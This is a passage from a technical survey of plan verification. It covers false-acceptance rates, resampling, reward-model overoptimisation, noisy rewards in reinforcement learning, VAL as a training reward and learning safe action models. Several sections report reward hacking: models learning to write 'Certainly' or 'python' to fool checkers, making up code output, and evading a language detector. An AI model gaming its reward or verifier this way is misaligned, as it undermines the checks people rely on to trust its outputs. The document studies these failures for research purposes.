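Language models have also become better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes this claim, and it counts a task as solved only if the plan passes VAL. Better plans leave fewer errors for a verifier to catch, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

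All these tests give the model a complete set of rules or use a domain whose rules it can be expected to know. Stechly and colleagues argue that such tasks are fundamental, because any other reasoning task must contain parts that require the same abilities. If so, a model that can't apply written rules is unlikely to judge plans well when the rules are unwritten. But a model that applies written rules well may still miss unwritten ones, so GPT-5's score on PlanBench is not evidence that it would notice the glass vase in the parcel.

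## Verifiers as filters and reward signals under optimisation

The error rates so far describe verifiers judging a given set of plans. Developers also use verifiers to pick one plan from many candidates and to train the model that writes the plans. A verifier that makes few mistakes on a test set can do much worse in these roles.

### The share of accepted plans that are wrong

Let $p$ be the share of candidate plans that are valid, $a$ the verifier's false acceptance rate and $b$ its false rejection rate. A candidate is valid and passes with probability $p(1-b)$. It is invalid and passes with probability $(1-p)a$. The share of accepted plans that are wrong is therefore

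$$w = \frac{(1-p)a}{(1-p)a + p(1-b)}.$$

In the Blocksworld test set on which GPT-4 did poorly as a judge, 31% of the plans were valid. On such a set, about 2% of the plans accepted by a verifier with $a = 1\%$ and $b = 0$ would be wrong. If only 1% of the candidates were valid, about 50% of the plans accepted by the same verifier would be wrong. The table gives $w$ for other values, with $b = 0$ throughout.

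| Valid candidates | $a = 10\%$ | $a = 1\%$ | $a = 0.1\%$ | $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 18% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 0% |

So the false acceptance rate has to be well below the share of valid candidates, which is hardest to achieve when the planner is bad and most needs checking. False rejections also raise $w$, because they remove valid plans from the accepted set. With 1% valid candidates and $a = 1\%$, raising $b$ from 0 to 50% raises $w$ from 50% to 66%. But if $a = 0$, every accepted plan is valid, however bad the planner is.

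### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Suppose a system draws plans until the verifier accepts one. Each candidate passes with probability $s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$. The probability that the verifier rejects the first $k-1$ candidates and then accepts a wrong plan is $(1-s)^{k-1}(1-p)a$. Summing over all $k$ gives $(1-p)a/s$, which equals $w$. Retrying therefore makes the system more likely to return a plan, but the chance that the returned plan is wrong stays at $w$.

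*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the version with a limit of $N$ attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer is

$$(1-w)\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

With $p = a = 1\%$ and $b = 0$, the chance that the system has returned a correct plan is 44% after 100 attempts and 50% after 500, and it never gets much higher. With $a = 0$, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500, and the system returns no plan in the remaining cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already pointed to this problem with unit tests and language-model judges. Because such verifiers can pass a wrong solution, one cannot rely on resampling to continue until a solution is correct, which is its appeal.

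The calculation assumes one task with a fixed $p$. Across tasks of different difficulty, resampling can make accepted plans much less reliable. Suppose a planner has a 50% chance of producing a correct plan on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, and again $a = 1\%$ and $b = 0$. With one attempt per task, 3% of the accepted plans are wrong, because the verifier accepts few plans for the impossible tasks. If the system resamples until the verifier has accepted a plan for every task, just over 50% of the accepted plans are wrong, including all of those for the impossible tasks.

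Real tasks vary this much, as GPT-4's repeated attempts at Blocksworld suggested. Iyengar finds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark but almost never solves 44 of them.

Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Suppose 10% of invalid plans each fool a judge 60% of the time, the other 90% never do, and the judge accepts any valid plan 90% of the time. A single verdict gives $a = 6\%$. The majority of a very large number of verdicts accepts nearly all valid plans, but it also accepts nearly all of the invalid plans that can fool a judge, which raises $a$ to 10%. If half the candidates are valid, $w$ rises from 6% to 9%. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Iyengar found that voting among language-model judges met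 this condition on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

### What training adds

Unlike resampling, reinforcement learning changes the planner itself. The planner generates several plans for a problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely, so the verifier's mistakes can change what the planner generates.

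In an idealised form of this training, the chance $\pi_0(y)$ that the original model writes plan $y$ changes to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, all accepted plans for a task become more likely by the same factor. The share of them that are wrong is still $w$, so this training does no more harm than resampling.

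Actual training can do more, for two reasons. First, a neural network doesn't adjust its plans for each task separately. A phrase that makes the judge accept incorrect plans may work on every parcel task, so it is easier to learn than correct plans, each of which is useless for most other tasks. Second, many learned verifiers give graded scores. Strong optimisation then favours the plans with the highest scores, which may be the ones the verifier overrates most.

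### Overoptimising a learned reward model

The best-known measurements of the second effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues could not afford to buy enough preference labels from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's scores for its answers.

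They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the answers of the optimised model. It is zero if nothing has changed. Choosing the best of $n$ answers by proxy score gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score relative to the start followed

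$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ selection and

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method.

Under both formulas, the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

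Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy scores can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus such noise, and the true score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise. Each extra point of proxy score then still brings half a point of true score on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but more optimisation doesn't lower the expected true score.

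Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

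How far one can safely optimise depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, the data can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those answers. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't guide further optimisation.

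Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. If the formula holds, more data helps very slowly, because doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Neither this study nor the 2022 one used human judgements, so we don't yet know how closely the curves match optimisation against real people's preferences.

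### Random and systematic errors in the reward

Planning usually allows a simpler reward, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the errors are random, a correct plan earns $1-b$ on average and an incorrect one earns $a$. The difference is

$$1 - a - b,$$

so as long as $a + b < 1$, correct plans earn more and training pushes in the right direction, only more weakly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this to correct the reward. If $r$ is the verdict, they train on $(r - a)/(1 - a - b)$, which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 20\%$, an accepted answer then earns 1.29 and a rejected one $-0.14$. The developer has to know the error rates, and the correction amplifies noise when $a + b$ is close to 1.

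*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the rewards used to train a model to write programs. The model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.878 when $a$ was 50% and $b$ was 5%, and 0.896 when $a$ was 5% and $b$ was 50%. When both were 50%, it was 0.781. The verdict is random at those rates, so that score presumably came from what the model could already do and a separate penalty for bad formatting, not from robustness to noise. Nearly all of the results come from single runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

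Real verifiers make systematic errors. Cai and colleagues cite measurements in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Rule-based checkers tend instead to reject correct answers. In one set of mathematics answers, 38% of those a rule-based checker rejected were correct, including some that gave an equivalent fraction.

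In their own experiments, training with a language-model judge gave worse results than training with a rule-based checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 25.2% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 41.1% after training with the rule-based checker and 29.6% after training with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% to 8.7% after training with the judge. The best results came from combining the rule-based checker with a correction for false rejections. A small language model estimated the rate of false rejections by rechecking some of the rejected answers.

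In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one fault at a time to a perfect checker for sums with decimals, to find out which errors cause harm. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
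| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The false rejections did little lasting harm because the models could learn to avoid the format. The false acceptances gave them something to aim for. With the checker that accepted close answers, it took about 50 training steps until nearly every wrong answer passed. Training of this kind compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward $r_i$ counts as

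$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When every attempt passes, they all count as zero and the model stops learning.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote after them. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the calculation, but the models that learned to write "python" then wrote some code and made up its output, so training rewarded them for not calculating.

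The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted close answers only above or only below the correct number, the checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at first, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. They also cite an earlier comparison in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training. Verifiers are usually compared by their accuracy on a fixed test set, so this comparison can favour the wrong verifier for training.

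Models can exploit rule-based checkers too. In another experiment, the checker rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The smaller model switched to Chinese, while the larger one inserted repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify the text.

Using the perfect checker at one step in ten mostly repaired the cases that had levelled off, but stopping the collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger word and learned to give correct answers alongside it. These are small models doing arithmetic with artificial faults, so false rejections may not always be so harmless. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, the checker rejected up to 45% of correct answers, depending on their format, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. Without a correction, training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, though it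 isn't clear which of the two errors was responsible.

### VAL as a training reward

A correct plan validator never accepts a plan that is invalid under its domain model, so a planner trained against it cannot learn to exploit false acceptances of that kind. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used the validator VAL to train Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model. They generated 40,000 problems with plans from ten competition domains and kept two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, for testing.

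Their baseline model learned to imitate the plans of a classical planner. The VAL-trained model first did one round of imitation, because the untrained model almost never earned a reward. It then wrote three plans per problem and received these rewards:

- $+1.0$ for a valid plan;
- $+0.1$ for a plan that can be executed but misses the goal;
- $-0.1$ for a plan with an unmet precondition;
- $0$ for syntax errors and other failures.

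| Training | Valid plans, ten familiar domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, three epochs | 82.9% | 0% |
| Imitation in a compact plan format, three epochs | 72.2% | 0% |
| One epoch of compact imitation, then VAL reward | 78.1% | 0% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The VAL-trained model used the compact format, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and it shows that the reward helped. The model reached about 80% after half an epoch of reinforcement learning, or 1.5 epochs in all, half as many as the baseline. But each epoch of reinforcement learning took about five times as long, so it saved no time overall. Results varied a lot between domains. In Blocksworld, the VAL-trained model solved 92% of problems and compact imitation solved 4%, but in Parking the VAL-trained model solved only 14% and compact imitation solved 62%. Each figure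 comes from a single run.

None of the models solved any of the 500 problems in the new domains. Rewarding the model for plans that VAL accepted in familiar domains didn't teach it to plan in unfamiliar ones. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the model's size, the small number of domains or the way the problems were written mattered more than the reward.

#### What the partial reward encourages

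VAL's soundness covers only the first of the four rewards. The other three are a design choice, and optimisation applies to them as well. In the parcel task, *open door* can be executed and misses the goal, so it earns $+0.1$. Picking the parcel up and putting it down again any number of times also earns $+0.1$. Suppose the model could instead attempt a real plan that succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise runs into an unmet precondition. The expected reward is

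$$q - 0.1(1-q) = 1.1q - 0.1,$$

which exceeds 0.1 only if $q$ is above 18%. On harder problems, pottering about safely pays better than trying.

Comparing plans within groups makes this worse. If two of the three plans have unmet preconditions and the third is valid, the standard formula gives $A = 1.41$ for the valid plan. If the third plan only opens the door, it also gets 1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between rewards of 1.0 and 0.1. The useless plan counts as below average only when a valid plan is in the same group. So the partial reward encourages useless plans mainly on problems where the model hasn't yet found a valid one. A plan with a syntax error also scores better than a well-formed plan with an unmet precondition, which is odd.

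In the new domains, the models respected most preconditions but went round in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. This looks like what the $+0.1$ reward would produce, but the baseline, which never received that reward, did the same. The reward therefore can't be the whole explanation and may have played no part. Repeating the training without it would help to show whether it contributed.

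#### Filtering training data with VAL

VAL can also select the examples that a model imitates. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this at ByteDance with a much larger model, which has 150 billion parameters and uses 15 billion at a time. The model had to write plans, complete partial ones or put shuffled actions in order. VAL alone couldn't check the last two tasks, since a valid plan might ignore the actions supplied. *ProtoReasoning* therefore also required a completed plan to keep the given actions in their places, and a reordered plan to use exactly the given actions.

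The training set combined 4,196 logic problems with 2,424 planning problems, selected from 34,123 by leaving out those that the model always or never solved. After training, the model's score rose from 46.7% to 53.0% on an internal planning test and from 82.7% to 86.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is more encouraging about transfer than the result for the small model, but because the planning and logic problems were mixed, it is unclear how much the VAL-checked plans contributed.

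### The limits of a sound reward

A yes-or-no verdict from a sound validator is a sparse reward. If the model has a 1% chance of writing a valid plan, a group of three plans will all be invalid 97% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Developers then have to choose between a warm start, which requires example plans, and partial rewards, which the model can earn without reaching the goal. A learned verifier that scores how promising a plan looks gives a signal on almost every attempt, which is an advantage even though the signal is sometimes wrong.

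Bugs in the validator also become part of the reward. VAL confuses certain atoms, so a model that came across this bug during training would earn the full reward for an impossible action. VAL also crashes on some valid plans, and the model would learn to avoid those plans.

Optimisation also exploits a badly stated goal, even when the validator is sound. Suppose the parcel domain included the action "throw", which moves a held parcel through an open door into the next room. *Pick up, open door, throw* is a valid plan for {parcel in B}, one step shorter than carrying the parcel. Training a model on VAL's verdicts would favour this plan because it has fewer steps to get wrong and is valid for every parcel. The goal doesn't require the parcel to arrive undamaged, so VAL would accept the plan even for the parcel with the glass vase. A classical planner searching for the shortest plan would choose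 it too.

The formula gives the share of accepted plans that will fail in the real building only if it uses the validator's false acceptance rate for that building. If 10% of the candidate plans would work there, and the validator accepts all of them along with 2% of the rest, about 15% of the accepted plans will fail, even if the program has no bugs.

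## How errors in the model become errors of the validator

The real robot needs a free hand to open the door, but the domain model omits this requirement. A correct validator therefore accepts both *pick up, open door, move to B, drop*, which fails on the robot, and *open door, pick up, move to B, drop*, which works.

Other errors in the file instead make the validator reject plans that work. Whether an error leads the validator to accept plans that fail or reject plans that work is predictable as long as all conditions are *positive*, meaning that preconditions and goals only require atoms to be true.

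### The direction of each error

When all conditions are positive, an action that is possible in a state stays possible if more atoms are true. An error that leaves too many atoms in the simulated state or removes a test can therefore only make the validator more lenient, while one that leaves too few atoms or adds a test can only make it stricter.

| Error in the model | Example | What it can cause |
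|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | "Open door" doesn't require a free hand | False acceptance of *pick up, open door, move to B, drop* |
| Missing delete effect | "Pick up" leaves "hand free" true | False acceptance of the same plan |
| Spurious add effect | "Move" always adds "parcel in y" | False acceptance of *open door, move to B* |
| False initial fact | "Door open" at the start | False acceptance of *pick up, move to B, drop* |
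| Missing goal condition | The person also wanted the door closed | False acceptance of plans that leave it open |
| Spurious precondition | "Move" requires a free hand | False rejection of every plan that carries the parcel |
| Spurious delete effect | "Open door" makes "hand free" false | False rejection of *open door, pick up, move to B, drop* |
| Missing add effect | "Drop" doesn't add "parcel in x" | False rejection of every delivery |
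| Missing initial fact | "Hand free" is absent at the start | False rejection of every plan that picks up the parcel |
| Spurious goal condition | The robot must end in A | False rejection of plans that end in B |

Each example assumes the rest of the model matches the building, but two errors can hide each other. Suppose the model omits the precondition of a free hand from "open door" and also wrongly requires an open door for "pick up". The validator then rejects the plan that picks up the parcel first and accepts the plan that opens the door first, and both verdicts are right. If someone later removes the spurious precondition, the validator will wrongly accept the plan that picks up the parcel first.

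### Negative preconditions

Suppose the door springs shut behind the robot. The real "move" deletes "door open" and adds "door closed", but the model lists neither effect. The robot has to deliver the parcel and come back to A. The validator accepts *open door, pick up, move to B, drop, move to A*, but in reality this plan fails at the last step because the door has closed. A plan that reopens the door before going back would work, but the validator rejects it because "door closed" is false in the simulation. The missing delete effect causes the false acceptance, and the missing add effect causes the false rejection, as in the table.

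Now suppose the author never introduced the atom "door closed" and wrote the precondition for opening the door as "not door open". The missing delete effect is then the only remaining error, and it causes both wrong verdicts. With negative preconditions, an extra atom in the simulated state can make an action impossible, so errors in effects and initial facts no longer have a fixed direction. Errors in preconditions and goals still do, because they only add or remove a test.

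The table applies again if the author gives every negated atom a positive partner, as the parcel model does with "door open" and "door closed", and makes every action that adds one atom of a pair delete the other. An author who forgets that the door springs shut then makes two errors, a missing delete of "door open" and a missing add of "door closed", and each has its own direction.

### A model that errs only on the safe side

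A false model can still give a guarantee if all its errors make the validator stricter. Write $W$ for the world and $M$ for the model, with $I$ for the initial state and $G$ for the goal. Assume that conditions are positive and that for every action $a$ in the model

$$\mathrm{pre}_M(a) \supseteq \mathrm{pre}_W(a), \quad \mathrm{del}_M(a) \supseteq \mathrm{del}_W(a), \quad \mathrm{add}_M(a) \subseteq \mathrm{add}_W(a),$$

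$$I_M \subseteq I_W, \quad G_M \supseteq G_W.$$

If the model $M$ has at least the true preconditions, deletes and goal conditions, and at most the true adds and initial facts, then every plan that is valid in $M$ works in $W$.

To prove this, let $S_k$ be the simulated state after $k$ actions of an accepted plan, and $T_k$ the real state. We show by induction that the robot can perform each action and that $S_k \subseteq T_k$.

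- At the start, $S_0 = I_M \subseteq I_W = T_0$.
- Suppose $S_k \subseteq T_k$ and the next action is $a$. The validator found that $\mathrm{pre}_M(a) \subseteq S_k$. Therefore $\mathrm{pre}_W(a) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}_M(a) \subseteq S_k \subseteq T_k$, and the robot can perform $a$.
- Any atom in $S_{k+1}$ is either in $\mathrm{add}_M(a)$, and so in $\mathrm{add}_W(a)$, or in $S_k$ and outside $\mathrm{del}_M(a)$, and so in $T_k$ and outside $\mathrm{del}_W(a)$. In both cases it is in $T_{k+1}$.
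- After the last action, $G_W \subseteq G_M \subseteq S_n \subseteq T_n$, so the real goal holds.

The earlier argument that an accepted plan will work required the domain model, the initial state and the goal to be correct. This argument holds even if all three are wrong, as long as the errors are in the safe direction. It still requires a correct validator, actions with a single outcome and no interference during execution.

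If we reverse all the inclusions, the same proof shows that every plan that works in the building is valid in the model. If the validator rejects a plan under such an optimistic model, the plan will fail in the building. A certificate of unsolvability also holds for the building, provided that the model includes every action the robot can perform.

A conservative model makes the validator reject good plans, and how many it rejects varies widely. Suppose nobody knows whether the robot needs a free hand to work the handle, and the model's author adds that precondition to be safe. If the robot can in fact use its elbow, the validator rejects one good order of actions but still accepts the other. Now suppose nobody knows whether the robot fits through the doorway while carrying something. Adding "hand free" to "move" rules out every delivery. In the extreme case, a model in which every action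 has an impossible precondition satisfies all the conditions of the proof but is useless. The author therefore needs some evidence about which preconditions can safely be left out.

### Learning a safe model from successful runs

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) get this evidence from records of plans that worked. They focus on settings where a failed execution is unacceptable and replanning is impossible, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body. Their algorithm receives *trajectories*, which record the complete state before and after every action of a successful run, for example while a person controls the robot. Each state lists the false atoms as well as the true ones, so the algorithm can learn negative preconditions such as "not door open".

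Let $s$ be the state before an execution of action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it. Over all recorded executions of $a$,

$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s, \qquad \bigcup (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \mathrm{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s'.$$

A statement that was false before even one successful execution can't be a precondition, and a statement that changed from false to true must be an effect. The algorithm then chooses the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects.

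The smallest set of effects is enough, even though the conservative proof required at least the true deletes. If one of an action's effects never appeared as a change in the recorded executions, the statement it makes true was already true before each of them, so the algorithm made that statement a precondition. The effect therefore changes nothing whenever the learned model allows the action. This lets Stern and Juba prove something stronger than the inclusion $S_k \subseteq T_k$. If the learned model allows an action in some state, the action is possible there and leads to exactly the predicted state. They call such a model *safe*.

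Their algorithm treats "move from A to B" and "move from B to A" as unrelated actions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends it to actions with parameters, so that the algorithm can learn about all moves from one observed move. Suppose this extended algorithm is given one run of *open door, pick up, move to B, drop* from the real building. The table leaves out learned preconditions that repeat a true one, such as "not holding parcel", which repeats "hand free".

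| Action | True preconditions | Extra precondition learned | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | door closed, hand free | none | – |
| Pick up (in room x) | robot in x, parcel in x, hand free | door open | Picking up the parcel while the door is closed |
| Move (from x to y) | robot in x, door open | holding parcel | Moving with an empty hand |
| Drop (in room x) | robot in x, holding parcel | door open | Dropping the parcel while the door is closed |

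The algorithm has found the precondition that the human author forgot, which is that the robot's hand must be empty when it opens the door. No successful run can remove this precondition, because the real robot never opens the door with its hand full. The extra preconditions do no harm to this plan, but the learned model rejects any plan in which the robot fetches a parcel from the other room, since it would have to walk there empty-handed.

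A learner that only looks for a model consistent with the recorded runs has no such guarantee. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful run. Several well-known learning programs could return such a model, and a validator using it would accept a plan that opens the door with a full hand.

#### How many runs it takes

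A learned model is safe however few runs the algorithm has seen. With no runs it contains no actions, so it accepts nothing except an empty plan. More runs only reduce the number of good plans it rejects. Stern and Juba prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned model allows a plan for at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new solvable tasks after

$$m = \frac{2 \ln d \cdot |A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

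runs. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions with their arguments filled in, $|X|$ is the number of state variables and $d$ is the largest number of values a variable can have. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The parcel domain has 9 such actions and 8 true-or-false variables, so for $\epsilon = \delta = 5\%$ the formula gives about 4,100 runs. With ten rooms instead of two, it gives more than 100,000.

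The version with parameters needs

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2K \ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $K$ counts the ways of combining a predicate with the parameters of an action. The $\ln 3$ arises because each combination can appear positively, negatively or not at all, and the 2 because this applies to both preconditions and effects. In the parcel domain $K = 24$, which gives about 1,100 runs for any number of rooms. Juba and colleagues work out an example with a truck and a package and get 324 runs. That figure uses $K = 6$ and leaves out the predicate for the package's location, which their actions also use. Including it gives $K = 8$ and 412 runs.

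These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm did far better in tests on 12 competition domains. It recovered the true model from a single run in 11 of them and from two runs in the twelfth. FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, also recovered every model but usually needed more observations. On the largest floor-painting task, it needed 52 recorded actions, compared with 16 for the safe learner. Juba and colleagues stopped each test when the learned model matched the true one. A user without the true model couldn't tell when to stop, but doesn't have to, because the learned model is safe throughout.

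A robot that follows its own learned model will not improve it. It performs an action only when all the learned preconditions hold, so its runs can't show that one of them is unnecessary. That evidence has to come from someone who isn't limited by those preconditions, such as a human operator.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

Both versions assume that each action has a single outcome, that the records are complete and correct, and that preconditions are plain lists of statements. The version with parameters also assumes that every parameter refers to a different object. If the only record of an action with parameters $x$ and $y$ uses the same object for both, the algorithm can't tell whether the effect belongs to $x$, to $y$ or to both. Juba and colleagues handle this case by splitting the action into variants that are possible only when the effect is certain, but the number of variants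 can grow exponentially.

Wrong records are more dangerous. Suppose the robot opens the door with an empty hand, but a faulty sensor reports once that it is holding the parcel. The record then shows "hand free" as false and "holding parcel" as true, so the algorithm permanently drops both "hand free" and "not holding parcel" from the preconditions. The learned model now allows the robot to open the door while holding the parcel. Juba and colleagues expect the method could handle random noise at known rates, but it would then guarantee only that the model is probably safe. They consider it impossible to learn a safe model if outcomes are random and the noise rates are unknown and differ between atoms.

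The states must also record everything that affects an action's outcome. Suppose a caretaker locks the door at night and no atom represents the time or the lock. If all recorded runs took place during the day, the learned model allows the robot to open the door at any hour.

The algorithm in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) can sometimes detect such a gap because it also uses failed attempts. It keeps track of all models consistent with the observations. If the robot opens the door by day but fails one night in a state that looks the same, no consistent model remains, so either the records are noisy or the representation can't express the true rules.

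While some models remain consistent with the observations, Aineto and Scala construct a pessimistic model, which allows only what all of them allow, and an optimistic one, which allows whatever any of them allows. The optimistic model needs a richer language, with alternative sets of preconditions and several possible outcomes per action. A plan that is valid in the pessimistic model will work, and a plan that can't succeed even in the optimistic model will fail. For the plans in between, the observations don't determine whether they will work. The two models converge as observations accumulate, and with enough of them both become the true model.

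Other work relaxes the assumptions about actions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that occur only under a condition. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers numerical quantities. Its basic algorithm needs observations of an action in enough sufficiently different states before it can use that action, and it needs more of them when more quantities are involved. An improved version can start from a single observation. For actions with random outcomes, *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) keeps the same rule for preconditions but learns a range for the probability of each effect.

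### Systematic and scattered errors

A validator whose model is wrong makes the same mistake about every plan that uses the incorrect part. In the parcel domain, it wrongly allows every attempt to open the door with a full hand. Replacing VAL with INVAL doesn't help because both read the same domain file.

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose gripper may have a permanent fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. Its attempts to lift them will either all succeed or all fail, so if the chance of a fault is 50%, three attempts are no better than one. If the gripper instead slipped at random half the time, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 87.5%. The paper's method lets the modeler mark which parts of the model are uncertain, and scores a plan by the probability that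 it works given that uncertainty.

One correction can remove a systematic error everywhere. Adding "hand free" to the preconditions of "open door" corrects the verdict on every affected plan, for every task that uses the file. A failed execution also helps locate the error. If the robot fails at "open door", either that action is missing a precondition or the real and simulated states already differed before it. Comparing the states shows whether they did.

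A failed action may not show how to correct the model. When the robot fails to open the door while holding the parcel in room A, five of the eight atoms are false, and any of them could be the missing precondition. If the robot has previously opened the door from the initial state, only "hand free" and "parcel in A" remain, because the other three were false then too. To tell these two apart, the robot has to try the door with an empty hand while the parcel is outside room A.

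Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, study this ambiguity on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and a hidden rule about four on-off settings decides whether a stage runs. In one recorded case, six observations per stage still left 20 possible rules for one stage and nine for the other. A language model proposed a single correction for each rule. Giving that correction half the weight and spreading the rest over all the possible rules reduced costs by only 2.14% compared with relying on the correction alone. The saving came from only some of the devices.

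Passing a set of tests doesn't identify the right correction either. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) used 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a given step. A conventional repair program finds a smallest set of edits that passes all the tests, but on average it recovered only 41% of the true edits. Several sets of edits can be equally small, and the true set may be larger. So even when one correction would fix the model, the user still has to find out which one.

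A false acceptance leads to a failed execution, which somebody will probably notice, but use doesn't reveal a false rejection because nobody executes a plan that the validator has rejected. A spurious precondition can therefore stay in the model file for years, especially if the planner finds another way to reach the goal.

A learned verifier's errors are usually harder to trace than a plan validator's. GPT-4 accepted some Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action and rejected others, although the same few rules applied to every plan, so there was no single line to correct. A developer who changes the prompt or retrains the model also has to measure the rates of false acceptance and false rejection again, since one may fall while the other rises.

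Error rates alone don't show how scattered the errors are. The repair study offers some indirect evidence, because it tested how well language models correct domain models, not how well they judge plans. The best of them, GLM 5.2, recovered 83% of the true edits, twice as many as the conventional program. Its repaired models passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. A user who tried it on a few of the other domains could easily have missed that failure.

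A majority vote can remove a learned verifier's scattered errors if they are independent, but it can't correct a false model when all the validators read the same file. Learned verifiers also make systematic errors, which voting doesn't remove. For example, language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers that begin with a stock phrase. The cause of a systematic error may have nothing to do with any action in the plan, in which case a developer can't find it by comparing the plan with a list of rules.

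When a language model writes the domain model, an occasional slip becomes a systematic error. If the language model omits one of an action's preconditions, the validator does not check that precondition in any plan that uses the action, but a person can read the domain file and add it.

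## Scoring a plan when the gaps in the model are known

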